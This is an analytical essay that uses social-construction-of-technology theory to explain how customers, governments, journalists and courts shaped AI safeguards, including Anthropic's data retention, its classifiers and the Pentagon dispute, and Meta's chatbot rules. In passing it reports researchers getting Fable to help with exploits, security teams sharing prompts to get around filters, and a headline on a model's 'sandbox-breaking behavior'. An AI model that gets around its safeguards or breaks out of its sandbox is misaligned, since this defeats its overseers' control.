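A 2026 dispute over data storage fits this pattern. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and required that all conversations with it be stored for 30 days. Anthropic said the records would help it detect attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train models on them. Storage is a safeguard here because a system that checks each message and then discards it can miss an attacker who splits an attack into harmless-looking messages.

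Many business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the supplier stores nothing. Forrester told its clients that the new rule overrode these agreements and that customers could not opt out. The next day, Microsoft was reported to be limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

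Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers generally understood why stored data helps safety. But a bank has to notify its own customers and update contracts when it lets another company hold its data. Strict rules also govern who may read some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports. These customers could agree with the safeguard's purpose and still be unable to accept it.

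Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its position "because they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes the remark and calls the data retention rule a big unforced error, since OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. Levie expected a compromise that would meet Anthropic's safety requirements while technically resembling zero retention.

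Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that on 19 August OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect patterns of misuse without keeping customers' data. On 20 August Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic was planning its own change. The source said the change had been in preparation for months, so OpenAI's preview probably did not prompt it, though competition in general may have.

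Anthropic announced the new system on 1 September. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyberweapons. It sends any warning to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic does not charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

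This is close to what Levie had predicted. He could have predicted from revenue alone, without a map of social groups, that Anthropic was likely to give way. To predict the form of the compromise, he also had to know that Anthropic's safety staff wanted monitoring and that the customers objected mainly to who held the data.

The outcome should be coded as "replaced" once the new system is running, if it does the same job, but the job may have changed slightly. A bank has good reason to act on a warning about a thief using a stolen password, but perhaps less reason to act on one about its own profitable project. Evidence of one attack on several companies may also be harder to piece together when each keeps its own records.

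In the meantime the safeguard is "kept for some customers only". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November version, 30-day storage remains the default, but eligible customers can use the model with zero retention until the new system is available to them. Anthropic keeps no stored records for those who do, though it called such records necessary in June.

Outsiders can't easily tell what role sales staff played in this change. Anthropic credits feedback from its customers' security, product, compliance and delivery teams, and does not mention its own sales staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of the American bank Wells Fargo as saying that his side helped shape the system. Anthropic's commercial staff may have argued for the change, or may only have arranged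 the meetings, as Walter Sear did for Moog.

Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Its account is promotional and quotes only pleased customers, so a company that switched to OpenAI in July would not appear in it.

### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same model as Fable and, to organisations it has approved, as Mythos. In Fable, filters called classifiers screen each request and send those involving high-risk hacking or most kinds of biology research to an older, less capable model. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in these fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. An approved organisation therefore pays nothing extra per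 token for the looser safeguards, but it has to apply and show who it is.

Fable's filters have become stricter at some times and looser at others. When Fable launched in June, Anthropic said it had deliberately made the filters cautious, and that they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it supplied code to exploit one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models worldwide.

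The government lifted the controls after 19 days, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Customers, by contrast, wanted fewer interruptions. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The article covers the September update, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity.

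Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, its classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1's, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

If it is right, Fable's filters should be coded as "kept", because only the false alarms have gone. If some dangerous requests now get through as well, the filters should be coded as "weakened". The total number of blocks falls in both cases, so an outside tester would need to run the kind of before-and-after test suggested for Gemini and include dangerous requests. The causes are easier to separate. Government action explains the stricter filter in July, and customer complaints help to explain the looser one in September.

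Counting Fable and Mythos as one model, the outcome is "kept for some customers only". This arrangement may help the filter survive. Security companies lose the most from a filter on hacking requests, and Anthropic would find their criticism hardest to dismiss. Once they have Mythos, they have less reason to demand that Anthropic loosen Fable for everyone.

They may even benefit from the restriction. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) argues that access to the strongest models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity. A security company that has Mythos might not want its competitors to have it. It would then support the filter for commercial reasons, even with no particular interest in safety, as the air tyre hypothesis suggests. This is an inference about motives. The advantage may also not last, because Anthropic keeps widening access. The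 first version of Mythos went to about 50 partners in April, and the programme had 150 by June. Business subscribers can now use Mythos 5.2 without individual approval inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic limits what these customers can do with the model instead of checking who they are.

People within a single company can disagree about the filter. Forrester predicted that the first document most security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for getting around its restrictions. The executive who signed the contract might consider the filter a sensible precaution, while the company's security testers try to defeat it.

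### The Pentagon refuses two limits

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, objected to limits in Anthropic's contract terms rather than to a filter. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from the later court opinion.

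In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later an official ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

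Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause, took effect on the day of that meeting. No customer had asked Anthropic to drop that promise, yet in the same week it kept two limits that a very powerful customer wanted removed. The idea that companies give in to commercial pressure does not explain both decisions. Anthropic may have cared more about the two limits, or it may have expected them to cost less, since a pause could have held back its whole business while the limits put one customer's contracts at risk. The designation raised the cost of keeping the limits, but only after Anthropic had refused to remove them.

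Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision two to one. The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that use of Claude in its systems by the department or its contractors posed a national-security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. By 20 November the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That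 day, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

The two limits count as "kept" because Anthropic still has them in its terms, but they can restrain only an organisation that uses Claude. If the department can buy a comparable model without them, the limits may stay in the terms without preventing any of the uses they prohibit.

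In the cause column, an analyst should record both a customer's refusal and government pressure. No law required Anthropic to accept the department's terms, and an ordinary customer who disliked a supplier's terms would have bought elsewhere. But the department also used a legal power to exclude the company, which affects contractors that might have been content with Anthropic's terms.

"The government" is also too broad for a single entry on the map. One department had ordered Claude out of its systems, but in June, three months after the designation, Anthropic was releasing Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Later that month the government approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Researchers at the Commerce Department tested Fable's new filter and, according to Anthropic, called it "extraordinarily strong".

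### What other customers did

The dispute did not stop large businesses from working with Anthropic. By September the company had discussed its new storage system with the banks and a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Its record share sale in November suggests that investors did not expect the designation to ruin it.

None of this shows that Anthropic gained business by refusing the Pentagon. A bank that chooses Claude to write software may not care about autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's sales could have grown solely because of customers like that. App-store rankings would not show it either, because they reflect a few days of downloads by private users, many of whom pay nothing, whereas a business can take months to change its AI supplier.

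Comparing contract renewals would be more informative. The designation gave defence contractors a reason to leave Claude that other companies did not have, so a gap between the two groups' renewal rates after March would give some idea of how much business Anthropic lost because of it. To find out whether the refusal attracted anyone, a researcher would have to ask new customers why they chose Claude, preferably without Anthropic's sales staff present.

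### Insurers and certificates

Insurers could give business buyers another reason to want a safeguard, depending on how they write their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so keeping a filter doesn't get a company better cover.

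An insurance policy that covers an AI agent only if it asks for approval before making payments would have the opposite effect. The customer would insist on the approval prompt, and the developer's sales staff could advertise it. A lower premium for customers who keep the prompt would have a similar effect, but to set that premium, an insurer needs to know how often the safeguard fails and what each failure costs.

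Developers do not yet have a standard way to measure such failures. Poireault reports that Anthropic has been drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. The framework is meant for developers, but an insurer could use the ratings to compare their products.

Certificates fit easily into the buying process because a purchasing department can ask for one on its questionnaire. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. An auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements without testing whether a given filter stops a given attack. The certificate may help sales staff close a deal, but a developer could weaken a filter and keep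 the certificate, as long as it followed its own procedures in doing so.

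## Reading the journalists, and the campaigners and courts that act with them

Reporters belong on the map of a safeguard only if their stories change what other people do about it. Those people are often campaigners, legislators or people who sue. Reporters don't build or sell the product, and many never use it outside their work. Unlike business buyers, they can't put pressure on a developer by refusing to sign a contract.

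### How a news story can affect a safeguard

A news story can make people concerned about a problem they have never encountered. For example, a parent who has never used a chatbot may read that one flirted with a child, and a legislator may read the same story that morning.

How reporters describe a problem also affects which solutions look sensible. Age limits are an obvious response to a story about children, but they do nothing for lonely adults. One victim in Reuters' August 2025 reports on Meta's chatbots was an adult. Robert Mahari of Stanford University, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), worried that policymakers would overemphasize age limits and neglect vulnerable adults.

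News stories often suggest who is to blame, and companies dispute it. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Tesla, after a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver had made a mistake. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how the publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of using AI to invent authors and their articles, blamed an outside supplier. A company has less reason to change its design if the public blames a driver or a supplier.

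A story can also give evidence to someone with the power to demand an answer. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the department halted the pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon whom the department could hardly ignore, had contacted it immediately after the story to ask about racial bias.

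Critical coverage does not always favour more safeguards. When Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis, possibly because the company had overcorrected for bias, the complaint was that a protective measure had gone too far. Google said it was working on a fix. So the map can't show journalists as a single group in favour of safety, because their position depends on what they present as the fault in each story.

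### Indonesian news sites as a social group

Wibowo (2024), in *The Social Construction Of Technology*, applied SCOT to coverage of ChatGPT in Indonesia and treated online media as a relevant social group. He searched Google for "ChatGPT", collected 23 articles from January to March 2023 and sorted them into three themes. Thirteen fell under "imagination", which covered articles that invited an emotional reaction. Seven fell under "navigation", which covered practical advice on using ChatGPT, and three under "context", which covered its use in a particular field, such as librarianship.

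Wibowo argues that most people learn about a new technology from media articles rather than by exploring it themselves, so the media help define what it is for. He concludes that the media coverage of ChatGPT raised fears of misuse, especially cheating, and that ChatGPT needs strict regulation.

His own list of articles makes it doubtful that the sites shared a meaning and so formed one group. One article reported a think tank's view that the government did not need to regulate ChatGPT, and another asked whether blocking it would be a step forward or back. Nine of the 13 imagination articles reported that ChatGPT had passed, or nearly passed, an exam. The sites may have agreed about what ChatGPT was, or just repeated the same foreign news.

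Wibowo also used ChatGPT to help identify the themes. He did not ask readers what they took from the articles or examine whether OpenAI changed anything. His study gives a reason to include the media in the map of social groups, but no evidence of how much they influence a design.

### How often products change after an incident

Xiao and colleagues come closer to measuring that influence. They studied 1,060 incidents from a public repository that draws mainly on news reports, so most had received some coverage. The organisations or people responsible made a public statement in 51% of cases. Content removals or product recalls followed in 11.4%, changes to the AI's design or development in 10.6%, and the end of a product or feature in 4.4%.

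These figures don't measure the effect of coverage, because some of the companies would have changed their products anyway and others may have made changes that nobody reported. A language model did most of the coding and matched human coders on 87% of the actions it classified. Still, the figures show that design changes rarely follow reported incidents. Xiao and colleagues add that investigative journalism rarely leads to accountability on its own. ProPublica exposed problems with a violence-analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had built for New York's Rikers Island jail, but the jail kept using it.

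Johnson and colleagues found a much higher rate of success, with 24 of 40 algorithms abandoned after someone called for it. They chose cases with a campaign and enough public documents to reconstruct it, so 60% is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. Their comparisons between cases are more useful, and suggest that owners were more likely to respond promptly when criticism was highly visible. For example, Zoom users complained that virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one complaint went viral.

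Courts and regulators could overrule an unwilling owner, but they usually took years. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home-care budgets. Few owners in the study explained why they gave up a system. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had motives they did not disclose, such as pressure from shareholders.

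A listed company might also respond to an incident by warning its investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator before and after each one. Only about 1% of the incidents led to a revision that mentioned the incident. Half involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor afterwards. Companies had to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Reported AI failures therefore seldom appear in these filings, though a company could fix a product without telling investors.

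### A timeline test for press influence

None of these studies can say whether a particular story changed a particular safeguard. To find out, an analyst can collect five dates:

- when the harm began
- when the company first knew of it
- when the story appeared
- when an official body responded, for example with an investigation or a lawsuit
- when the company changed the product

The analyst should also note when the reporter first contacted the company, because the company may act before the story appears. Finally, the analyst should look for signs that the company had already planned the change, such as an earlier announcement, a test version or internal messages.

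A change that the company had scheduled before any reporter called is poor evidence of press influence, although a story may have brought it forward. The evidence is stronger if the company had long known about the harm and acted only when the story was imminent, because the publicity was new. If a regulator stepped in between the story and the change, the analyst also has to ask whether the regulator was responding to the story or had begun work earlier.

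The dates can be hard to find. Allmendinger and colleagues had no recorded start date for 865 of their incidents, so they used the date under which a database listed each one. The date when the company first knew is even harder to find and may emerge only through a leak or a lawsuit.

### Meta's rules for romantic chats with minors

Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent its questions, before the story appeared.

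Internal messages in a court filing from a later lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general suggest that Meta's staff had raised the problem almost two years before the company shut teenagers out. Outsiders usually don't know when a company's staff raised a problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Meta releases its companion chatbots, despite objections from some safety staff |
| 20 February 2024 | A meeting summary says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants rules "less restrictive than proposed" |
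| March 2024 | Employees write that Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls for the chatbots |
| August 2025 | Reuters asks about the rules, Meta removes some passages, and Reuters publishes |
| August 2025 | Two US senators call for a congressional investigation |
| January 2026 | Meta removes teenagers' access to its AI companions until it has a new version |
| 26 January 2026 | The court filing becomes public, about a week later |

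Meta disputes this reading of the filing. DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit conversations with minors and still rejected the controls that staff proposed. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls".

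The timeline strongly suggests that Reuters prompted the August change. Stone said Meta was revising the document, so Meta may already have planned some revision. But it had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, including, it seems, one that allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". It would also be quite a coincidence if a general revision had prompted the removal at that time.

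Earlier stories had not been enough to get the passages removed. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had reported that some resembled children. A company can treat a bad conversation as a malfunction more easily than it can a written rule that its own lawyers approved. In SCOT's terms, the document changed who was to blame. Reuters also made public a view of the chatbots that some of Meta's safety staff had argued for, without success, since 2024.

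Meta changed the text of its rules in August. Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently, and Meta declined to release the new version. Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety group Heat Initiative, told TechCrunch that she would not take the company's word for the change and demanded that it publish the guidelines. Coding the safeguard "Meta's rules forbid romantic chats with children" as "kept" since August 2025 therefore relies on Meta's word alone. The rules also don't show whether a chatbot would refuse such a chat, which a tester with a child's account could have checked.

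It is unclear whether Reuters' reporting led Meta to remove teenagers' access in January, because Meta had other possible reasons. By then it faced the senators' demands and the New Mexico suit, and it presumably knew what the filing contained before the public did. It might also have wanted time to build the parental controls it had earlier refused.

### Three days on Instagram

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image. One feature let people put any adult with a public Instagram account in a generated picture by mentioning the account. Meta opted these account owners in by default and did not notify them when someone used their photos.

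*Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* (Lacsina) describes how screenshots soon spread on social media, where people asked whether they had ever agreed to this. *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) lists objections from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the talent agency CAA and several actors. The OECD's database of AI incidents, which groups news reports, has an entry dated 8 July, *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). On the afternoon of 10 July, Meta added a note to its launch announcement saying the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

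Meta is unlikely to have planned to withdraw a feature three days after launching it, so criticism was almost certainly the cause. It is harder to say whose, because Meta cited only "feedback" in its statement. The union and the agency represent famous people whom Meta might not want to fight in public or in court, and ordinary users had already made the feature look bad without help from reporters. The press may have mainly passed on objections that Meta would have heard anyway.

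The concession was also smaller than some headlines implied. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Meta kept Muse Image itself and planned to offer it to advertisers within weeks. The generator still accepts photos, so someone could presumably save a stranger's picture and upload it. The withdrawal may also be temporary. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey write in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta was discontinuing the feature, but Lacsina reports that Meta told TechCrunch it had paused the rollout and might reintroduce it.

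Meta withdrew this feature in three days, but took nearly two years after staff objected to shut teenagers out of its companion chatbots. This may be partly because actors have a union and agents, while teenagers do not. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users when an AI system harms them. The usage Meta stood to lose may matter as much. Few people could have come to depend on a feature in three days. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had warned colleagues that sexualised conversations could become a dominant use of the chatbots among teenagers, according to Storyboard18. His warning also implies that Meta would lose a good deal of usage by removing the chatbots.

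### Grok's images and the EU ban

Pressure through legislation takes longer. In January 2026, sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an outcry. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply almost eleven months later, on 2 December, according to the European Commission. The ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July and also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

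The outcry may have led to the ban, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Legislators might already have been working on such a ban, or might have added it to the amendment because of the images. Comparing drafts from before and after January would help to decide. Because of the ban, any later coding of Grok also has to separate earlier restrictions from later ones. A restriction that xAI adopted in January could have been a response to publicity, customers or existing laws, whereas one that took effect in the EU in December has an obvious legal cause.

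### Age limits

After news stories and lawsuits about children, several companies restricted younger users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, for negligence after her son became emotionally attached to a chatbot and died by suicide. The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Unlike a reporter's question, a lawsuit requires a response from the company, and it may force the company to hand over internal documents that journalists then report on.

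On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that this version blocks romantic and sexual chats and is not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. It also has tighter limits on topics such as violence and eating disorders. Parents who have linked their accounts receive alerts in a few high-risk situations but can't read the conversations.

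OpenAI puts users in this version if they state an age in that range, or if a model estimates from their account and behaviour that they are under 18. Adults the model misclassifies can prove their age, in some countries with a government ID. If such a model wrongly flagged 1% of 100 million adults, a million people would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

Elgan, a technology columnist, thinks the teen version of ChatGPT is a good idea if it works, but calls it an admission of guilt. He argues that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less addictive and leaves adults with the harmful version because attachment is profitable. He says this is the only available conclusion, which goes too far, because adults may want some of these features and a company can have reasons other than profit for letting them choose. Elgan himself notes that the adult version already deflects conversations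 about suicide, and that the teen version is only slightly stricter on that subject.

His complaint still shows what the term "age limit" obscures. If the safeguard is "the chatbot does not claim to have feelings for the user", OpenAI has kept it for only some customers. An age limit can also have a second use for a company, as the air tyre did for racing cyclists. The company can respond to the most damaging story, the one about a child, while leaving the adult version largely unchanged. Mahari's worry about neglected adults and Elgan's criticism a year later both concern this gap in protection for adults.

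In September 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude to adults, according to The AI Downside's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026), which collects users' reactions from the technology forum Hacker News. Several users were less concerned about Anthropic losing teenage customers than about having to prove that they were adults themselves. One wrote that if Anthropic asked for identification, "I'll simply cancel and use an open model". Another pointed out that an ID document would give Anthropic their name and address, which it could not work out from their conversations.

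These are stated intentions, and the user who threatened to cancel also said that they barely used their subscription any more. The privacy objection is stronger. An age limit that relies on a stated birth date barely inconveniences adults, but it stops only children who give their real one. A reliable check protects more children but links adults' private conversations to their legal identity. The limit doesn't protect these adults, and those who mind most can switch to a model that runs on their own computer. A company that wants to satisfy reporters and courts without losing these users therefore has a reason to announce a firm limit and enforce it lightly. Finding out whether a company has done this requires testing the age check as well as reading the terms.

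### Stories that changed nothing

The cases above are a poor sample because the companies in them changed something. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan groups the Instagram withdrawal with a Google Earth AI feature that lasted one day. A quick retreat makes a good story, but nobody has much reason to write about a feature that still works the same way months after reporters criticised it.

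Incident databases reduce this problem, since they also contain cases with no response. But Richards and colleagues warn that such databases depend on press coverage, which favours surprising or controversial events, and that the one they studied draws almost entirely on English-language media. A fault that a company corrects before any reporter hears of it will not appear. The record therefore lacks many stories that led to no change and many changes that happened without a story, and both omissions make the press look more influential than it is.

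A fairer test would start with every article that criticises an AI safeguard in a given month. A researcher could write down the change each article would require, then check all the products for it a year later. The comparison group would be similar complaints on user forums that no reporter took up. The two groups would still differ, because reporters pick the complaints they expect to matter.

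Comparing companies would avoid some of these problems. In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's rules but not its rivals'. If other companies' chatbots were then just as willing to flirt with a user who claimed to be 13, and only Meta's became stricter that autumn, the Reuters story would be the most likely cause. If they all became stricter together, it could be because the companies all feared the next story, or the lawsuits and laws that might follow it.

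## Weighing the groups: why some meanings win

From early 2024, some of Meta's safety staff objected to its companion chatbots without success, but Meta deleted part of its rules once Reuters asked about them. The staff and the reporters had similar views of the chatbots, so a map that records only what each group thinks of a safeguard can't explain why the reporters succeeded where the staff had failed.

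The central argument of Klein and Kleinman's 2002 critique of SCOT is that the method shows which group succeeded but not what gave that group the capacity to succeed.

### What the case histories leave out

Klein and Kleinman examined Bijker's histories of the bicycle, the plastic Bakelite and the fluorescent lamp. Bijker repeatedly says that a group or design succeeded, but he does not specify why. He describes closure as a consensus without explaining how the groups reached it.

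Bijker mentions power only in passing. He refers to the rhetorical power of speed in the bicycle's history, for example, but does not say why talk of speed persuaded people. He also notes that the Edison Company's patents gave it a strong position in lighting. But a patent helps only a company that can defend it, and Bijker does not ask which companies could.

Fluorescent lamp manufacturers and electricity companies, for example, settled on a "high intensity" lamp, which kept households buying plenty of electricity, over a "high efficiency" design that would have let them buy less. Bijker remarks that "the public was not informed", but does not examine how the two industries kept the decision to themselves. Even if every household had wanted the efficient lamp, the result would have been the same. The electricity companies also had more power than the manufacturers, who knew they could not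 promote any kind of lighting without the electricity companies' help and so gave in to their demands.

### Access, dependence and resources

Klein and Kleinman's remedy is to study the formal and informal "rules of play" that give some groups an advantage before any dispute begins. An analyst would start with who is allowed to take part in the decision. They cite research on American defence procurement, in which a small circle made most decisions and could exclude others, so the weapons reflected that circle's interests. In AI, OpenAI's safety reviewers have a right to be heard before a major release, but the company's leaders decide, and users have no formal role.

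The analyst would then ask who depends on whom. A government agency that is the only buyer of a weapon can largely dictate its design, while a manufacturer with other customers has more freedom to refuse. A buyer also gains power if it can go to another supplier. This helps explain the stalemate between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had many other customers and the Pentagon could turn to other developers, so neither had to give way.

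Whether a group is concentrated or dispersed also matters. A few large firms can coordinate more easily than millions of consumers, each of whom has little at stake. Often a private consumer can only choose whether to buy the product. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers about storing their conversations, while people who disliked Gemini's stricter filters could leave a one-star review.

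Finally, Klein and Kleinman distinguish four kinds of resource:

- Economic resources: labourers could not afford the early bicycles, so manufacturers had no reason to design for them.
- Political resources: a group that can influence policy can use it to shape a technology in its own interest.
- Cultural resources: a group has an advantage if its case rests on something most people take for granted. In AI, few people need persuading that a chatbot should not flirt with a child, but the case for protecting lonely adults takes longer to make.
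- Technological legacies: a group can link a new device to an older one that people already like. A developer might present an agent's approval prompt as a version of the permission requests on a phone.

This list is more useful for finding evidence than for weighing it. Klein and Kleinman do not say how much political influence makes up for a lack of money, and they acknowledge that they chose breadth over depth. The remedy can also become circular if an analyst concludes that a group was powerful because it won, so the evidence of its power has to be independent of the outcome.

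### Bijker's answer

SCOT's founders had accepted part of this criticism before Klein and Kleinman published it. Pinch wrote in 1996 that critics who faulted SCOT for neglecting social structure and power "have a point". He attributed the neglect to the early case studies, which concentrated on design, and not to the approach itself.

Bijker's 1995 book offered an answer in the idea of the technological frame, which rules some options out and makes the remaining ones easy for its members to see. Bijker also argued that finished artefacts reinforce power, writing that they "form the micropolitics of power" (quoted in Bicycle Research Project's *Wiebe Bijker's Bicycles, Bakelites and Bulbs*, 2013). On this view, a group that gets its design adopted also makes it harder for others to propose a different one later.

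The way a company measures success can weaken a group's influence, which a list of the group's resources could miss. Suppose a company judges every release by how users respond in live trials. A safety researcher who worries about a slow harm and can't express it as a number is at a disadvantage before anyone discusses the release, even if no executive overrules them. Technology ethics workers described a similar situation when Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed them in 2023.

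But the frame does not explain how live trials became the company's test. To explain that, an analyst needs to know who controls the budget and who must approve a launch. Klein and Kleinman complain that Bijker connects frames to power only near the end of his book, and too vaguely. Prell, who used SCOT to study the youth services website in Troy, describes the frame as a "catch-all concept" for structural influences. In that project, a foundation would not pay until it had seen a prototype. That requirement explains the prototype more directly than anyone's frame does.

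Bijker's answer is therefore incomplete. Frames help explain why a group overlooks an option and why an old victory lasts, but not why one group's frame prevails over another's, which was Klein and Kleinman's question.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

A survey by Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, offers some evidence on whether meanings or power separate the groups around AI. They used SCOT's idea of interpretive flexibility to study transparency in generative AI. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they questioned 250 end-users, 94 builders (who developed AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (who worked on AI regulation or advised on it).

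Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features, several of which count as safeguards, and said whether an AI tool they used had each one. Users may encounter six of the features while using a tool: AI labels, plain explanations, confidence indicators, usage limits, source citations and the hidden instructions that guide the system. The other seven concern how the company governs the tool, and include independent audits, information about training data and a way to challenge a harmful answer.

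Users, policymakers and builders mostly wanted the same things from transparency, which would be surprising if they differed mainly in what it meant to them. When asked what mattered most in using AI, all three groups put accuracy and privacy first. All three also named protecting privacy as one of their top two goals for transparency. The other goal was safety and reliability for users and policymakers, and fairness for builders.

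The groups differed much more over what they thought they were getting.

| Group | Average importance of the features (0 to 100) | Average share reporting a feature as available | Say current practice reflects their needs "very well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 81.9 | 46.9% | 28% |
| Builders | 83.7 | 65.1% | 53% |
| Policymakers | 83.2 | 60.2% | 49% |

Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance and call the gap a "power signal". The gap was about 35 points for users and roughly half that for builders. The groups valued the features almost equally, so differences in what they wanted cannot explain why the gap was larger for users. Smith and colleagues suggest that the features suit builders because builders have the most influence over what companies make.

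A system card is a document that describes how a system was built and what its known risks are. Among builders, 73% knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 29% of users. Users who knew of them also found them less useful than builders did. A company can therefore publish a lot about its safeguards without informing most of the people the safeguards are for.

The one clear difference in priorities also suggests that power helps decide which meanings win. About a third of policymakers put a high priority on knowing whether AI had produced something, compared with 13% to 15% of users and builders. The European Union's marking rules and a similar Californian law provide this information, so the group closest to lawmaking has obtained laws on a subject that the other two care about less. But the people in the survey did not necessarily write those laws, and legislators may have had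 reasons that the survey did not cover.

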